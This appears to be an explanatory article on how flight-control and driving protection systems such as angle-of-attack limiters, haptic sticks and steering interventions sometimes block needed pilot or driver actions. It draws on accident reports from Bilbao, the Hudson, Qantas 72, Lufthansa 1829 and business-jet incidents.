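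The first officer had reasons to think that this use of the rudder was safe. In training, American encouraged pilots to use the rudder to help control roll, and one simulator exercise exaggerated the effect of a wake on an aircraft of this size. Designers had allowed only for a single full rudder input followed by a return to steady flight, but one of the airline's managers told investigators that most of its pilots believed the structure could take alternating full inputs below a certain speed, known as the manoeuvring speed. An FAA handbook encouraged this misunderstanding by stating that "any combination of flight control usage" should be safe below that speed.

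The NTSB's members disagreed about emphasis, and two voted against a change that listed the rudder's design ahead of the training among the contributing factors. But the Board as a whole asked for a certification standard on pedal sensitivity, which did not exist, and noted that heavier pedals would make quick full reversals harder. In effect, it wanted a soft limit added to the hard one. Some other airliners already had a different remedy, with rudder actuators too weak to overcome high air loads whatever the pilot commands.

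Flight 587 is therefore strong evidence against assuming that a trained pilot has thought through a forceful input. It is weaker evidence against the 777's approach, which relies on strong resistance that the A300-600's pedals lacked. Even the hard stop did not always hold the rudder within its limits. In 1997 the rudder of another American Airlines A300-600, Flight 903, went past them during an upset, after the speed rose quickly and a pilot apparently pressed hard against the stop.

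### Adding resistance to a hard limit

Designers can keep a hard limit and also use force in the stick to show the pilot where it is. Today's Airbus sidestick cannot do this because it is a spring and damper with no force feedback, according to *Design of a Haptic Feedback System for Flight Envelope Protection* (van Baelen, Ellerbroek and colleagues, 2018). *Flying by Feeling* (van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues) reports that when the computers overrule a pilot, the pilot may lose track of what the aircraft is doing, even if a light or a sound announces the intervention. The captain of the A321 near Paris in 2012 had no such light or sound, and never realised that the protection had come on.

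The group at Delft University of Technology built a stick that gives four cues. When the aircraft enters the zone where a protection begins to act, the pilot feels a tick, a push of 10 newtons (roughly the weight of a litre of water) that lasts a tenth of a second. The stick then gets steadily stiffer as the aircraft approaches the limit. It shakes when the speed is close to the minimum. When the computers raise the nose automatically, or the pilot needs to lower it, the stick's resting position shifts to show the movement required.

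*Evaluation of a Haptic Feedback System for Flight Envelope Protection* (Van Baelen, Ellerbroek and colleagues, 2019) tested haptic cues with eleven professional pilots, who averaged about 9,400 flight hours. The pilots flew a simulated A320 with and without the cues, and with and without the angle-of-attack cap. In one scenario, a sudden windshear on the approach forced them to fly close to the stall to avoid losing height. In the other, they had to fly an approach as slowly as they judged safe while ice built up and raised the stalling speed. The researchers measured height lost, accuracy, how close the pilots came to the limit and how long they spent in the protected zone. The pilots also answered radio calls, to test how much attention they had to spare.

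The cues made no significant difference to performance or safety, and each pilot tended to fly about equally well with or without them. They did not interfere with normal tasks, and the pilots clearly preferred having them. In an earlier Delft experiment, similar cues improved performance in both scenarios without changing workload ratings.

The null result came from only eleven pilots, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The simulator's control-law model also oscillated in some windshear runs, and it worked so badly in icing with full protection that there are no data for that condition. The researchers had expected that pilots might trade any added safety for better performance, as drivers do when they speed up with lane-keeping help, but the study detected no change in either. On this evidence, pilots like force feedback and can use it, but its effect on safety is unproven.

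In one windshear run, a pilot used the stick as the designers had hoped. The pilot pulled until the tick, eased off a little, pulled harder as the stick stiffened, and then held it near the point where it began to shake, pushing forward slightly each time it did. This skill could prevent a stall in an aircraft without a hard limit, while in an aircraft with one it is a convenience.

### Hard and soft steering in the same car

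Driving simulators allow a cleaner comparison of the two approaches than aviation does, because a 777 and an A320 differ in many other ways. In *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change*, Itoh and Inagaki (2012) gave drivers one of three kinds of help when they tried to move into a lane where another vehicle was hidden in the blind spot: a warning sound, a steering wheel that became heavier, or a system that cancelled the driver's steering. Cancelling the steering prevented more collisions than the heavier wheel. In a fuller report on the lane-change work, the heavier wheel and the warning performed almost equally.

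Drivers found the hard protection as acceptable as the other two systems. By contrast, drivers in earlier simulator experiments readily accepted automatic braking but only partly accepted, or did not accept, a system that blocked a lane change (described in Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012, *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*). Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine act when they have failed to, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want. The computer in those earlier experiments never made a mistake, so drivers were not reacting to false activations.

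A computer can correctly detect one danger and still miss a worse one. In *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる* (roughly, "machines can prevent human-error accidents"), Inagaki (2018) imagines a driver behind a petrol tanker that brakes suddenly. The driver cannot stop in time and tries to swerve, but a hard protection has detected a car in the next lane and holds the wheels straight.

Alzamili (2020), in *Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions*, put drivers in much the same position. For half of the 48 drivers, the wheel's resistance rose from 1 to 9.6 newton-metres when a lane change looked dangerous, but they could overpower it. For the other half, the car steered itself and ignored the wheel until the danger passed. The system could detect some of the hazards but not others, including a car ahead that stopped suddenly just after the system had blocked a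 lane change because of a motorbike. Drivers could hardly ever avoid that car by braking alone.

| Collisions per 48 hazardous events | Heavy wheel | Automatic steering |
|---|---|---|
| Side collision, hazard the system detects | 6 | 0 |
| Rear-end collision, hazard the system detects | 1 | 3 |
| Side collision, hazard the system misses | 23 | 20 |
| Rear-end collision, hazard the system misses | 9 | 20 |

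The automatic steering prevented all side collisions when the system could detect the hazard, as a hard limit should. But it left drivers less able to deal with hazards the system did not detect, and they hit the car in front more than twice as often. Drivers with the heavy wheel also braked sooner, perhaps because they could still feel the car through the wheel. Drivers preferred the automatic steering when the system could detect the hazard and the heavy wheel when it could not.

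The totals were close, at 39 collisions for the heavy wheel and 43 for automatic steering, but they depend on how often the experimenter included undetectable hazards. Half the events involved one, far more than a usable product would meet on the road. When the same laboratory widened the sensors' coverage and kept every hazard within it, the results clearly favored automatic steering. Muslim and Itoh, in *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, report 27 collisions in 40 events without help, 10 with the heavy wheel and none with automatic steering. A mixed system had five. It used resistance when the driver had some chance of seeing the other vehicle, and took over only when the vehicle was in the blind spot. Drivers trusted the mixed system more than the fully automatic one, even though it allowed more collisions.

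The case for a soft limit gets weaker as the automation gets better information about the situation. An airliner's computers measure the angle of attack well but don't detect the mountain, which may be why the argument between Airbus and Boeing has lasted so long.

### Pushing through and misreading

A soft limit prevents an accident only if the operator gives way to it. In Inagaki and Sheridan's model, its chance of success equals the hard limit's chance multiplied by the probability that the driver abandons the manoeuvre on feeling the resistance. Operators are probably least likely to give way when they are frightened or convinced that they face a different danger. One of the Delft pilots decided that escaping the windshear mattered more than the stall warnings and stick forces, and kept pulling despite them. This pilot consistently had the worst results in the windshear scenario.

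The operator may also feel the force and misunderstand it. In an early test of the Delft stick by Ellerbroek, Rodriguez y Martin and colleagues (2015), people could tell when the system was limiting their actions, but could not consistently tell when the aircraft's condition had changed. A stiffer stick can mean that the pilot is asking for too much, or that ice has shrunk the flight envelope while the pilot's inputs have stayed the same. The 777's column is similarly ambiguous because it gets heavier near the stall and also, by design, as airspeed increases. The Delft group later added markings to the pilot's main display that show the limits and the size and direction of the stick forces. *Supplementing Haptic Feedback Through the Visual Display of Flight Envelope Boundaries* (de Rooij, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) tested these markings with fifteen Airbus pilots and a simulator instructor.

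Practice may help with both problems. Muslim and Itoh trained 42 drivers on the mixed steering system in weekly sessions. Without the system, the drivers had 77 collisions in 168 hazardous events. With the system and only a manual to read, they had 26. The number fell to 8 after one session of practical training and to zero after a second. But the drivers met the same four types of hazard every week, so they may have learned to expect the hazards as much as to understand the system.

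## When a limit works as designed and blocks a needed action

On the night of 7 February 2001, an Iberia A320 hit the runway at Bilbao, in northern Spain, so hard that the airline wrote the aircraft off. Nothing on it had failed beforehand. Both pilots were pulling back to raise the nose for landing, but the angle-of-attack protection kept the nose from rising.

### Five seconds at Bilbao

Flight 1456 was arriving from Barcelona with 143 people aboard. A captain with 10,805 hours of experience was supervising the pilot flying, who had 423, according to *Accident of aircraft Airbus A-320-214, registration EC-HKJ, at Bilbao Airport* (2006), the report by Spain's air accident investigators, CIAIAC. Mountains near the airport often make the air turbulent when the wind blows from the south. The aircraft had met a 55-knot wind at 6,000 feet, but the control tower reported only 8 knots at the surface.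 The crew disconnected the autopilot at 400 feet and continued by hand.

Most of what followed took about five seconds:

1. Just above 100 feet, the aircraft flew into an updraft with its angle of attack at around 10 degrees. The pilot flying pushed the stick forward.
2. A downdraft then cut the angle by 5 degrees, and the pilot pulled back. The captain pulled too. An A320's two sidesticks are not connected, and the computers add their movements together. The total soon passed 10 degrees of nose-up stick.
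3. Another updraft raised the angle again, at an average of 3 or 4 degrees per second. The protection came on.
4. A change in the wind took 6 knots off the airspeed in one second. The pilots kept pulling, but the elevators hardly moved and the nose stayed less than 2 degrees above the horizon.
5. Below 50 feet, the captain selected full thrust to abandon the landing. The engines were idling and could not respond in time.

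The aircraft hit the runway while descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, with a peak load of 4.75 g. The nose gear collapsed, and the A320 came to a stop after 1,100 metres. One passenger had serious injuries and 24 other people had minor ones, probably all from the evacuation.

With full flaps, the protection should begin at 12 degrees and cap the angle at 15. The actual angle never went above 10.

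### A trigger that looked ahead

The software on this A320 switched the protection on when

α + f × dα/dt > α_prot

Here α is the measured angle of attack, dα/dt is its rate of change in degrees per second, and α_prot is the threshold. The factor f depends on how far back the stick is. It is 0 below 5 degrees, 1 above 10 degrees, and rises evenly in between. The computers were therefore acting on a projection of the angle up to one second ahead. Airbus had added this "phase advance" term so that the protection would come on earlier if a pilot manoeuvred very aggressively.

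Suppose the angle is 9 degrees and rising at 4 degrees per second. The left side of the formula is 9 with the stick at neutral, so the protection stays off, but it is 13 with the stick well back, which turns the protection on. Adding the two pilots' stick inputs together makes this more likely. If each pilot pulls 5 degrees, either pull alone leaves f at 0, but the sum makes it 1. CIAIAC thought the protection would probably have stayed off if the two pilots had not pulled at the same time.

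Because f is 0 when nobody is pulling, a gust alone could not trigger the protection early. But pilots use the stick to respond to gusts, and at Bilbao they pulled back to counter a downdraft and were still pulling when the next updraft arrived. The stick was then well back and the angle of attack was rising fast, the same readings the computers would have received if a pilot had been pulling the aircraft towards a stall.

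The formula is also especially sensitive to quick gusts. If the angle swings smoothly by *a* degrees either side of its average every *T* seconds, and f is 1, the projected angle swings by

a × √(1 + (2π/T)²)

If the angle of attack swings between 5 and 10 degrees, roughly the range at Bilbao, and each cycle lasts eight seconds, the projected angle peaks at 10.7 degrees and the protection stays off. If each cycle lasts four seconds, the projected angle peaks at 12.2 degrees and the protection comes on, although the actual angle never exceeds 10.

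This explains why the protection came on, but not why the nose stayed down, since a full pull should still have commanded 15 degrees. CIAIAC notes that the protection also damps the phugoid, a slow oscillation in which an aircraft repeatedly trades height for speed. If the aircraft is losing speed while the protection is on, the damping lowers the nose. CIAIAC suggests that the loss of airspeed at Bilbao had this effect just as the aircraft reached the runway. By a standard approximation, a phugoid lasts √2 × π × V/g, where V is the airspeed, or about 34 seconds at the speed of Flight 1456, so there was no need to damp one with five seconds left.

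Pulling back on the stick also kept the protection on. To switch it off, a pilot had to push the stick forward, either by 8 degrees for 0.2 seconds or by half a degree for 0.5 seconds.

Airbus tested this explanation in simulations. Its engineers estimated the wind from the differences between a simulated flight and the recorded one. When they put that wind and the pilots' stick movements into the simulator, the simulated aircraft behaved like the real one. This match is weaker evidence than it seems because the wind estimate came from the same recording. Simulations of earlier software, without the phase advance term, did not reproduce the accident, which is stronger evidence for the explanation.

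### What Airbus changed

Airbus's next software standard, certified in mid-2001, removed the rate of change from the trigger. It also made the protection easier to switch off below 200 feet. If the angle of attack is more than 2 degrees below the threshold, the pilot now only has to ease the stick to between neutral and 8 degrees back. Removing the rate of change probably would have saved Flight 1456, but the easier release probably would not have done so by itself, because the pilots' combined pull was more than 10 degrees. According to CIAIAC, the protection still works as well as before against aggressive manoeuvres, so including the rate of change apparently hadn't added much.

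Airlines had until December 2002 to install the new software. In the meantime, crews who expected gusts had to fly at least 10 knots above the minimum selectable speed and land with less flap, which raised the threshold from 12 to 14.5 degrees. If a sink-rate warning sounded below 200 feet, they had to abandon the landing immediately. Flight International reported that this was the second time Airbus had modified the protection's control law.

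CIAIAC lists one other known case, before Bilbao, in which the protection activated incorrectly. On 24 September 1999, an A320 landing at St John in Canada on a turbulent night touched down too early and hit construction barriers, without casualties. CIAIAC reports that the protection prevented a gentle flare. Optical illusions and the crew's late recognition of the danger also helped cause the accident, so how much the protection contributed is less clear than at Bilbao.

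### Two readings of the Hudson landing

The changes CIAIAC describes did not remove the phugoid damping, which seems to have played a part in the landing of US Airways Flight 1549 on the Hudson eight years later. The NTSB's accident report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), refers only to "features" of the protection that can weaken a pilot's command. But a technical passage that a pilot quotes in the forum thread *Sully's Flare on the Hudson* attributes the weakened response to the damping, which is active while the protection is on.

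Earlier in the glide, the protection had been useful because the captain could not stall the wing by pulling back too far while distracted. As the aircraft descended from 1,200 feet to 200, its angle of attack ranged between 7 and 9 degrees. The limit was 11 degrees until the flaps came out near the end of that descent, so the captain was flying only a few degrees below it while also talking to controllers and choosing where to come down.

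Extending the flaps raised the cap to 17.5 degrees. The protection came on at about 150 feet, and the captain began the final pull at 100 feet, seven seconds before the aircraft hit the water. The stick reached its stop two seconds before impact. The aircraft still touched down at about 14 degrees, which was 3.5 degrees below the cap and also below the 15.5 degrees at which the protection by then began.

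The favourable reading is that the protection worked as intended, because it gave the captain the most performance available at that moment without risking a stall. The NTSB asked for better training but not a software change. The FAA case study supports a more critical reading, because it states that the protection "inhibited the flare".

The effect of the missing degrees is uncertain. Airbus's certification for landing on water assumed a descent angle of half a degree, or about 2 feet per second at 125 knots. Flight 1549 was sinking at 12.5 feet per second. If another 3.5 degrees of angle of attack had given the wing 15% more lift for the last two seconds, the sink rate would have fallen by almost 10 feet per second. This estimate is probably too high, because the aircraft would have needed some of that time to pitch up and would have lost speed doing so.

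The NTSB's simulator trials suggest that speed mattered more. Pilots who knew the scenario in advance tried to meet the half-degree target without engine power. In 11 of the 12 usable runs, they hit the water at slopes between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees, compared with 3.4 on the real flight. The exception was an Airbus test pilot who came in fast, levelled off a few feet above the water and let the aircraft slow down. The trials don't show how the other pilots would have done without the damping.

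The two readings compare the A320 with different alternatives. The A320 probably did better than an aircraft with no protection, which the captain could have stalled by pulling fully back at 50 feet. But it probably did worse than an A320 with the same cap and no phugoid damping near the surface would have. A phugoid at 125 knots lasts about 29 seconds, so the damping reduced the captain's control to prevent an oscillation that had no time to develop. Airbus's simulation of the last 300 feet showed that the aircraft behaved as designed, but did not test whether the design was right for that height.

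### The same problem in business jets

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Gulfstream Aerospace Corporation Airplanes* (2020) describes a night landing at Teterboro, New Jersey, in February 2020 by a Gulfstream G500, a fly-by-wire business jet, in wind gusting to 27 knots. The jet's angle-of-attack limiter came on during the flare, and the aircraft hit the runway at 900 feet per minute with the stick fully back. The FAA restricted crosswind landings and raised approach speeds, but a similar landing occurred on another G500 flight on 4 April 2022. The limiter came on about 12 feet above the ground, after a series of large, rapid stick movements, according to AIN's *Gulfstream* (2022).

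The G500's limiter combined the angle of attack, its rate of change and the pilot's stick input, as Airbus had done until 2001. In both landings it "erroneously predicted" that the pilot's commands would stall the wing, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Gulfstream Aerospace Corporation Airplanes* (2022). The FAA named the pilots' rapid, alternating inputs as the main cause of the activations, but added that gusty air had induced those inputs. A pilot landing in gusts has to make corrections, so calling this pilot error would be misleading.

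The FAA judged its earlier restrictions inadequate and adopted much tighter ones, including a ban on landing when winds or gusts exceeded 15 knots. In September 2022, 31 months after the Teterboro landing, American and European regulators approved new software that removed the crosswind limits, as AIN's *FAA, EASA OK G500/600 Flight Control Software Fix* (2022) reports. The FAA (2023) later required a software update.

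An Embraer Praetor 500 had a different problem on 21 September 2023, when its limiter came on and would not switch off. The jet was approaching St Simons Island, Georgia, with eight people aboard. At 162 feet a probable gust raised its angle of attack from about 7 to 12.8 degrees in two seconds, and the limiter came on. The angle quickly fell again, but the limiter stayed on for the remaining 13 seconds. According to the NTSB's *EMBRAER S A EMB-545*, it would disengage only if three conditions held:

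- the angle of attack was about 2 degrees below the threshold;
- the airspeed was more than 1.1 times the reference stalling speed;
- the load that the pilot requested stayed within 0.3 g of the actual load for one second.

The pilot was moving the stick back and forth to control the aircraft, so the requested load kept changing and the last condition never held. The limiter was also weakening the aircraft's response, which probably widened the gap between the requested and delivered loads. Stronger attempts to regain control therefore made the limiter less likely to release it.

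The copilot saw the stick movements and told the pilot to take it easy. Thurber reports in *NTSB Cites Flight Control Laws in Praetor 500 Accident* that the pilot replied, "It's not me". The jet hit the ground at about 1,000 feet per minute with roughly 10 degrees of angle of attack unused. The landing gear punched through the wings, but nobody was hurt.

Embraer's April 2025 software update turns the limiter off whenever the pilot commands nose-down and the angle and speed conditions are met. It also lets the elevators respond more strongly while the limiter is on.

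### From an intention to a trigger

All of these rules are intended to prevent a stall. A computer can't test for that intention directly, so designers have to translate it into measurements, thresholds and conditions. They choose these with certain situations in mind, but the rule also applies in every other situation that produces the same numbers.

| Landing | Rule | Where the rule makes sense | Where it caused trouble |
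|---|---|---|---|
| Bilbao | Start early if the angle is rising fast and the stick is back | A pilot pulling violently | Pilots correcting for gusts |
| Hudson | Weaken the nose-up response to damp a phugoid | A slow oscillation with height to spare | A flare just above the water |
| St Simons Island | Keep limiting until the requested and actual loads agree | A smooth return to normal control | A pilot struggling against the limiter |

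Accurate sensors don't prevent this kind of failure. At Bilbao, the measured angle of attack was well within limits, and the false activation came from the projection. More testing might help, but only if the tests include pilots who react to the system, because the failure at Bilbao required both gusts and stick movements. A simulation with gusts alone would have kept f at 0, and one with stick movements in calm air would have shown the phase advance working as intended.

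These landings are a weak argument against capping the angle of attack, because none of them killed anyone and a stall at the same height easily could. That doesn't justify every rule around the cap, though. Airbus, Gulfstream and Embraer all changed their software but kept the protection.

### Could the pilots have overridden it?

An override helps only if the pilot can notice the restriction, decide to remove it and act while the aircraft still has time to respond. At Bilbao the crew had about five seconds, and less than that once the protection activated. The captain of Flight 1549 had seven seconds from the start of the final pull. The G500 crew in 2022 had perhaps one second, if their aircraft was sinking at 900 feet per minute like the one at Teterboro.

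Airbus pilots can override the protections indirectly by switching off air data units, but that takes far too long for any of these cases. Pushing the stick forward was quick enough in principle. At Bilbao, a half-second push would have released the protection, but the aircraft would have sunk about 10 feet in that time, and the pilots would then have had to pull back and wait for the nose to rise. Pushing forward is also the opposite of what a pilot about to hit the runway wants to do. The "override button" on the A320's sidesticks cancels only the other pilot's stick. Used early enough, it might have kept the combined pull too small to trigger the protection, and CIAIAC wanted Iberia to train its crews to use it.

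A dedicated switch would have been faster, but pilots first have to know that they need it. The Praetor crew had 13 seconds, and neither pilot showed any sign of realising that the limiter was on, although the main display marks it in yellow. The NTSB reviewed the operator's flight data and found 43 earlier approaches on which the limiter had come on. The operator said the crews were unaware of it every time.

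A soft limit doesn't depend on this diagnosis, because a pilot who wants more nose-up can pull harder. The pilots at Bilbao and in the G500s were already doing that while well below the stall angle, so a soft limit might well have allowed them to land normally. It would have been riskier over the Hudson, where the captain was also pulling the stick as far as it would go, but at a speed where the wing could produce little more lift. With a soft limit, nothing would have stopped the same pull from stalling the aircraft.

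In June 2023, another Embraer crew recovered after the limiter came on by abandoning the landing instead of working against the limiter. According to Thurber, their aircraft lost 14 knots in about a second at 197 feet, and the limiter came on. They immediately selected takeoff thrust. The aircraft sank to 97 feet before it began to climb, about six seconds later, with the limiter still on. The captain at Bilbao also decided to abandon the landing, but the aircraft was already below 50 feet and it was too late. Embraer now tells crews to abandon the approach if the limiter comes on between the final stability check and the flare, but crews can do this only if they notice that the limiter is on.

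## When false sensor data turn the machine against the crew

At Bilbao and in the business jets, the sensors measured the air correctly, but the rule the computers applied to the measurements caused trouble. When the measurements are false, even a sound rule can put a healthy aircraft into a dive. The pilots then have to work out which part of the machine is wrong and take control away from it while the aircraft is losing height.

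### How flight computers choose between sensors

An airliner measures its angle of attack with small vanes on the sides of the fuselage, which turn to line up with the airflow. Vanes can freeze or bend, and the units that process their signals can fail, so an Airbus has three of each. The flight computers compare the three values and discard one that disagrees with the other two, a process engineers call voting.

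On the Airbus A330, the computers read the three angles 25 times a second and find the middle value. If one angle differs from that value by more than a set threshold for more than a second, the computers reject its air data unit for the rest of the flight. They do this without alerting the crew, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), an accident report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB).

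Comparing each reading with the median works well when one sensor fails. If the readings are 2.9, 3.1 and 15 degrees, the median is 3.1 and the computers reject the third reading. But suppose sensors 1 and 2 freeze at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees during a climb while sensor 3 keeps working, and the rejection threshold is 2 degrees (an invented figure).

1. At first the true angle is 4.4 degrees, so all three readings agree.
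2. The aircraft speeds up and needs a smaller angle to produce the same lift. The true angle falls to 3 degrees. The median is now 4.2, and sensor 3 is only 1.2 degrees away from it.
3. The true angle falls to 1.5 degrees. Sensor 3 is now 2.7 degrees from the median, and after a second the computers reject it.
4. The two frozen sensors differ by only 0.4 degrees, so further comparisons find nothing wrong. The computers use their average of 4.4 degrees, almost three times the true angle.

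Voting identifies the reading that disagrees with the others, which is the false one only if most of the sensors are right. Designers can usually count on a correct majority if sensors fail independently. Suppose each sensor has a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour. The chance that two of the three fail independently in the same hour is about 3 × (10⁻⁵)², or three in ten billion. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause, such as ice, that also disables a second sensor, the chance of losing two is about three in ten million, a thousand times higher.

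Airbus encountered a version of this problem before the A330 entered service. The aircraft has one vane on the left of the fuselage and two close together on the right. When it flies partly sideways, both right-hand vanes can be wrong by a similar amount. In December 1991, on a test flight of the A340, which shares the A330's flight control system, the two right-hand vanes were temporarily wrong and the computers rejected the correct left-hand one. Airbus rewrote the algorithm, but the new version had a different flaw that nobody found for almost 17 years.

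### Qantas 72 and the 1.2-second gap

In the new algorithm, the computers still compared all three angles, but they used the average of sensor 1, on the left, and sensor 2, on the right, to control the aircraft. If either one differed too much from the median, the computers ignored both and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. Airbus considered this the longest an aircraft could rely on an old value while manoeuvring. After the 1.2 seconds, the computers accepted one new average without first checking whether the sensors agreed.

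On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an A330 with 303 passengers and 12 crew, was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth. One of its three air data units began to send spikes, brief false values mixed in with correct ones. The unit had probably been attaching the value of one measurement to the label of another. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later, and the captain flew by hand. After two minutes of this, two spikes arrived with the wrong spacing:

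1. The first spike in the angle of attack made the computers hold the last good value, 2.3 degrees.
2. This spike lasted less than a second, so the computers did not reject the unit.
3. A second spike, of 50.6 degrees, was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out. The computers averaged it with the correct 2.3 degrees from sensor 2 and got about 26 degrees.
4. An angle that large would mean a deep stall. The angle-of-attack protection commanded 4 degrees of nose-down elevator. A separate function, which counters the tendency of a swept-wing aircraft to pitch up at high speed, added another 6.
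5. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling.

The captain immediately pulled back on the stick, but for about 1.8 seconds it had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. The aircraft had fallen 150 feet by the time it responded normally, and it lost 690 feet in all before climbing back. Less than three minutes later, more spikes caused a second, milder pitch-down, and this time the stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds.

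The pitch-downs injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew members, and 12 of these people were seriously hurt. Among occupants whose seat belt use investigators could establish, 31% of those wearing belts were injured, compared with 93% of those seated without one. A quicker or stronger pull on the controls would not have helped the people who had already left their seats.

The crew could have prevented the first pitch-down only by switching off the air data part of the faulty unit during the two minutes before it, but nothing indicated that they should. The warning display showed a fault in the unit's inertial part, which measures the aircraft's motion, but none in its air data part. False stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding, and caution messages kept appearing. The ATSB concluded that nobody could reasonably have expected the crew to choose the right switch in that time.

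Two other Qantas flights had the same kind of fault without a pitch-down. In September 2006, the same unit failed on the Flight 72 aircraft, and the crew took 30 minutes to switch off the unit's air data, after an intermittent fault light drew their attention to it. In December 2008, a different unit failed on another A330. By then Airbus had told crews to switch off a unit's air data whenever the warning about its inertial part appeared, and the pilots did so within 28 seconds. On Flight 72, a crew acting that fast would have switched off the data about a minute and a half before the first pitch-down.

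### How rare is rare enough?

Flight 72 was the only known case of this failure in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. From this, the ATSB calculated a rate of less than 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The certification guidance allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per hour for a failure with "hazardous" effects, which can include serious injuries or a few deaths, so the flawed design was acceptable by that standard.

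One event gives only a loose estimate of a rate, though. If the true rate were 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, twice the permitted maximum, the expected number of events in 28 million hours would be 5.6, but there would still be about a 2.5% chance of seeing one or none. The record therefore doesn't establish whether the design met the standard.

The ATSB had better evidence for classing the effects as hazardous rather than "catastrophic", the category that includes the loss of the aircraft. A false activation of the angle-of-attack protection was most dangerous near the ground, where the design limited its effects the most. Below 500 feet, the protection waited two seconds before acting, and by then the computers would have rejected a unit with a persistent false value. The function that added the other 6 degrees worked only at high speed with flaps and landing gear retracted. In simulations just above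 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing.

Airbus removed the 1.2-second hold. The new algorithm also monitors each sensor for oscillating values and, if it finds any, rejects that sensor's unit for the rest of the flight, according to a separate notice on the repair (ATSB, 2011). Qantas had an interim version on its A330s by November 2009.

Another possible safeguard was to compare the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch. An aircraft flying level with its nose 2 degrees above the horizon has an angle of attack of about 2 degrees, so a value of 26 cannot be right. Unlike a fourth vane, which might ice up with the other three, this check uses different information. But every check adds complexity, and Airbus had no particular reason to add this one because it believed that the algorithm could handle any failure of a single unit. Its engineers had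 considered spikes, but the unit's manufacturer had not identified repeated spikes as a way the unit could fail. The ATSB thought that systematically testing all types of input, especially when the algorithm switched modes, would probably have exposed the flaw.

### Lufthansa 1829 and two frozen vanes

Airbus had identified one way that false angle-of-attack data could make an A330 pitch down, in which two air data units supplied false data at the same time. Using the unit manufacturers' failure analyses, it estimated the probability at less than one in a billion per flight hour. Such an analysis can easily miss ice, which forms on the vanes outside the units and can affect several vanes at once.

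On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa Flight 1829, an Airbus A321, took off from Bilbao in rain with 109 people aboard. As it climbed towards 19,500 feet, where the air was at −35 °C, angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 froze at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees, according to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency. The false readings had no effect for several minutes because they were normal for a climb and below the thresholds that trigger the aircraft's stall protection.

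Those thresholds fall as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, because the wing then stalls at a smaller angle. By the time the A321 reached Mach 0.675 (67.5% of the speed of sound), alpha prot, where the protection begins, had fallen to 4.2 degrees and alpha max, the cap, to 5.8. The angle-of-attack reading used by the computers had stayed at 4.5 degrees, which was now above alpha prot.

The captain had noticed the protection's warning band rising unusually fast on the speed scale. The copilot reduced the climb and then disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose a little. Disconnecting the autopilot immediately activated the protection, because with the autopilot on, the protection activates only when the angle of attack is a full degree above alpha prot.

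Normally, the protection lowers the nose until the measured angle returns to alpha prot, then stops. Here the measured angle could not change, so the computers kept lowering the nose. The dive added speed, which pushed the thresholds down further. In the protection's command formula, the pilot's pull *s* runs from 0 at neutral to 1 at the stop. To balance a frozen reading, the pilot has to pull until the commanded angle equals it:

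s = (α_frozen − α_prot) / (α_max − α_prot)

At Mach 0.675 this gives (4.5 − 4.2)/(5.8 − 4.2), or about a fifth of the stick's travel. Later, at Mach 0.79, the captain had to hold about two-thirds. If alpha max falls below the frozen value, *s* exceeds 1 and even a full pull cannot stop the nose from dropping. Airbus warned crews of this a month later.

The copilot pulled the stick as far as three-quarters of the way back, but the descent reached 4,000 feet per minute. About 45 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the captain took over and pulled the stick fully back. The aircraft levelled off at 27,000 feet after losing about 4,000 feet. During the descent, the computers had rejected unit 3, the only one with a working vane.

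The pilots had stopped the dive without removing its cause, and the captain had to keep pulling back on the stick to stay level. They found no suitable procedure in their handbook. They reset two flight computers, which changed nothing, and exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians. A fault message on board referred to sensor 3, so the technicians suggested switching off unit 3 if necessary. The crew switched it off, saw no effect, and switched it back on. The technicians then looked at the angles that the aircraft had transmitted and realised that the other two sensors might have frozen. Fifty-five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the crew switched off unit 2. With unit 3 already rejected, the computers had only one unit left, so they changed to alternate law, which stopped the protection and allowed the captain to release the stick.

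The technicians had spent much of the 55 minutes trying to work out which vanes had frozen. The emergency procedure that followed makes this unnecessary, because switching off any two of the three units works whichever vanes have frozen.

At low speed, the thresholds are far above 4.5 degrees, so with the same frozen vanes the protection would not have responded in normal law even if the wing had been about to stall. The readings on Flight 1829 stayed frozen for about an hour and a half, until the descent.

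### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known case of false angle-of-attack data involved the Boeing 737 MAX, which has conventional controls and no Airbus-style limit on its angle of attack. Its engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit further forward, and at high angles of attack they produce extra lift that tends to raise the nose. This could make the control column lighter to pull as the aircraft approached a stall, but certification rules require the pull to get heavier. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. When the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the measured angle was high, MCAS tilted the whole tailplane to push the nose down.

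MCAS left the column connected to the elevators but moved the tailplane without any command from the pilot, so it replaced the pilot's input rather than capping it. The design also let pilots respond by pulling on the column, trimming the tailplane back with switches on the control wheel, or turning off the tailplane's electric motor with two cutout switches. On paper, this gave 737 MAX pilots more authority than A320 pilots.

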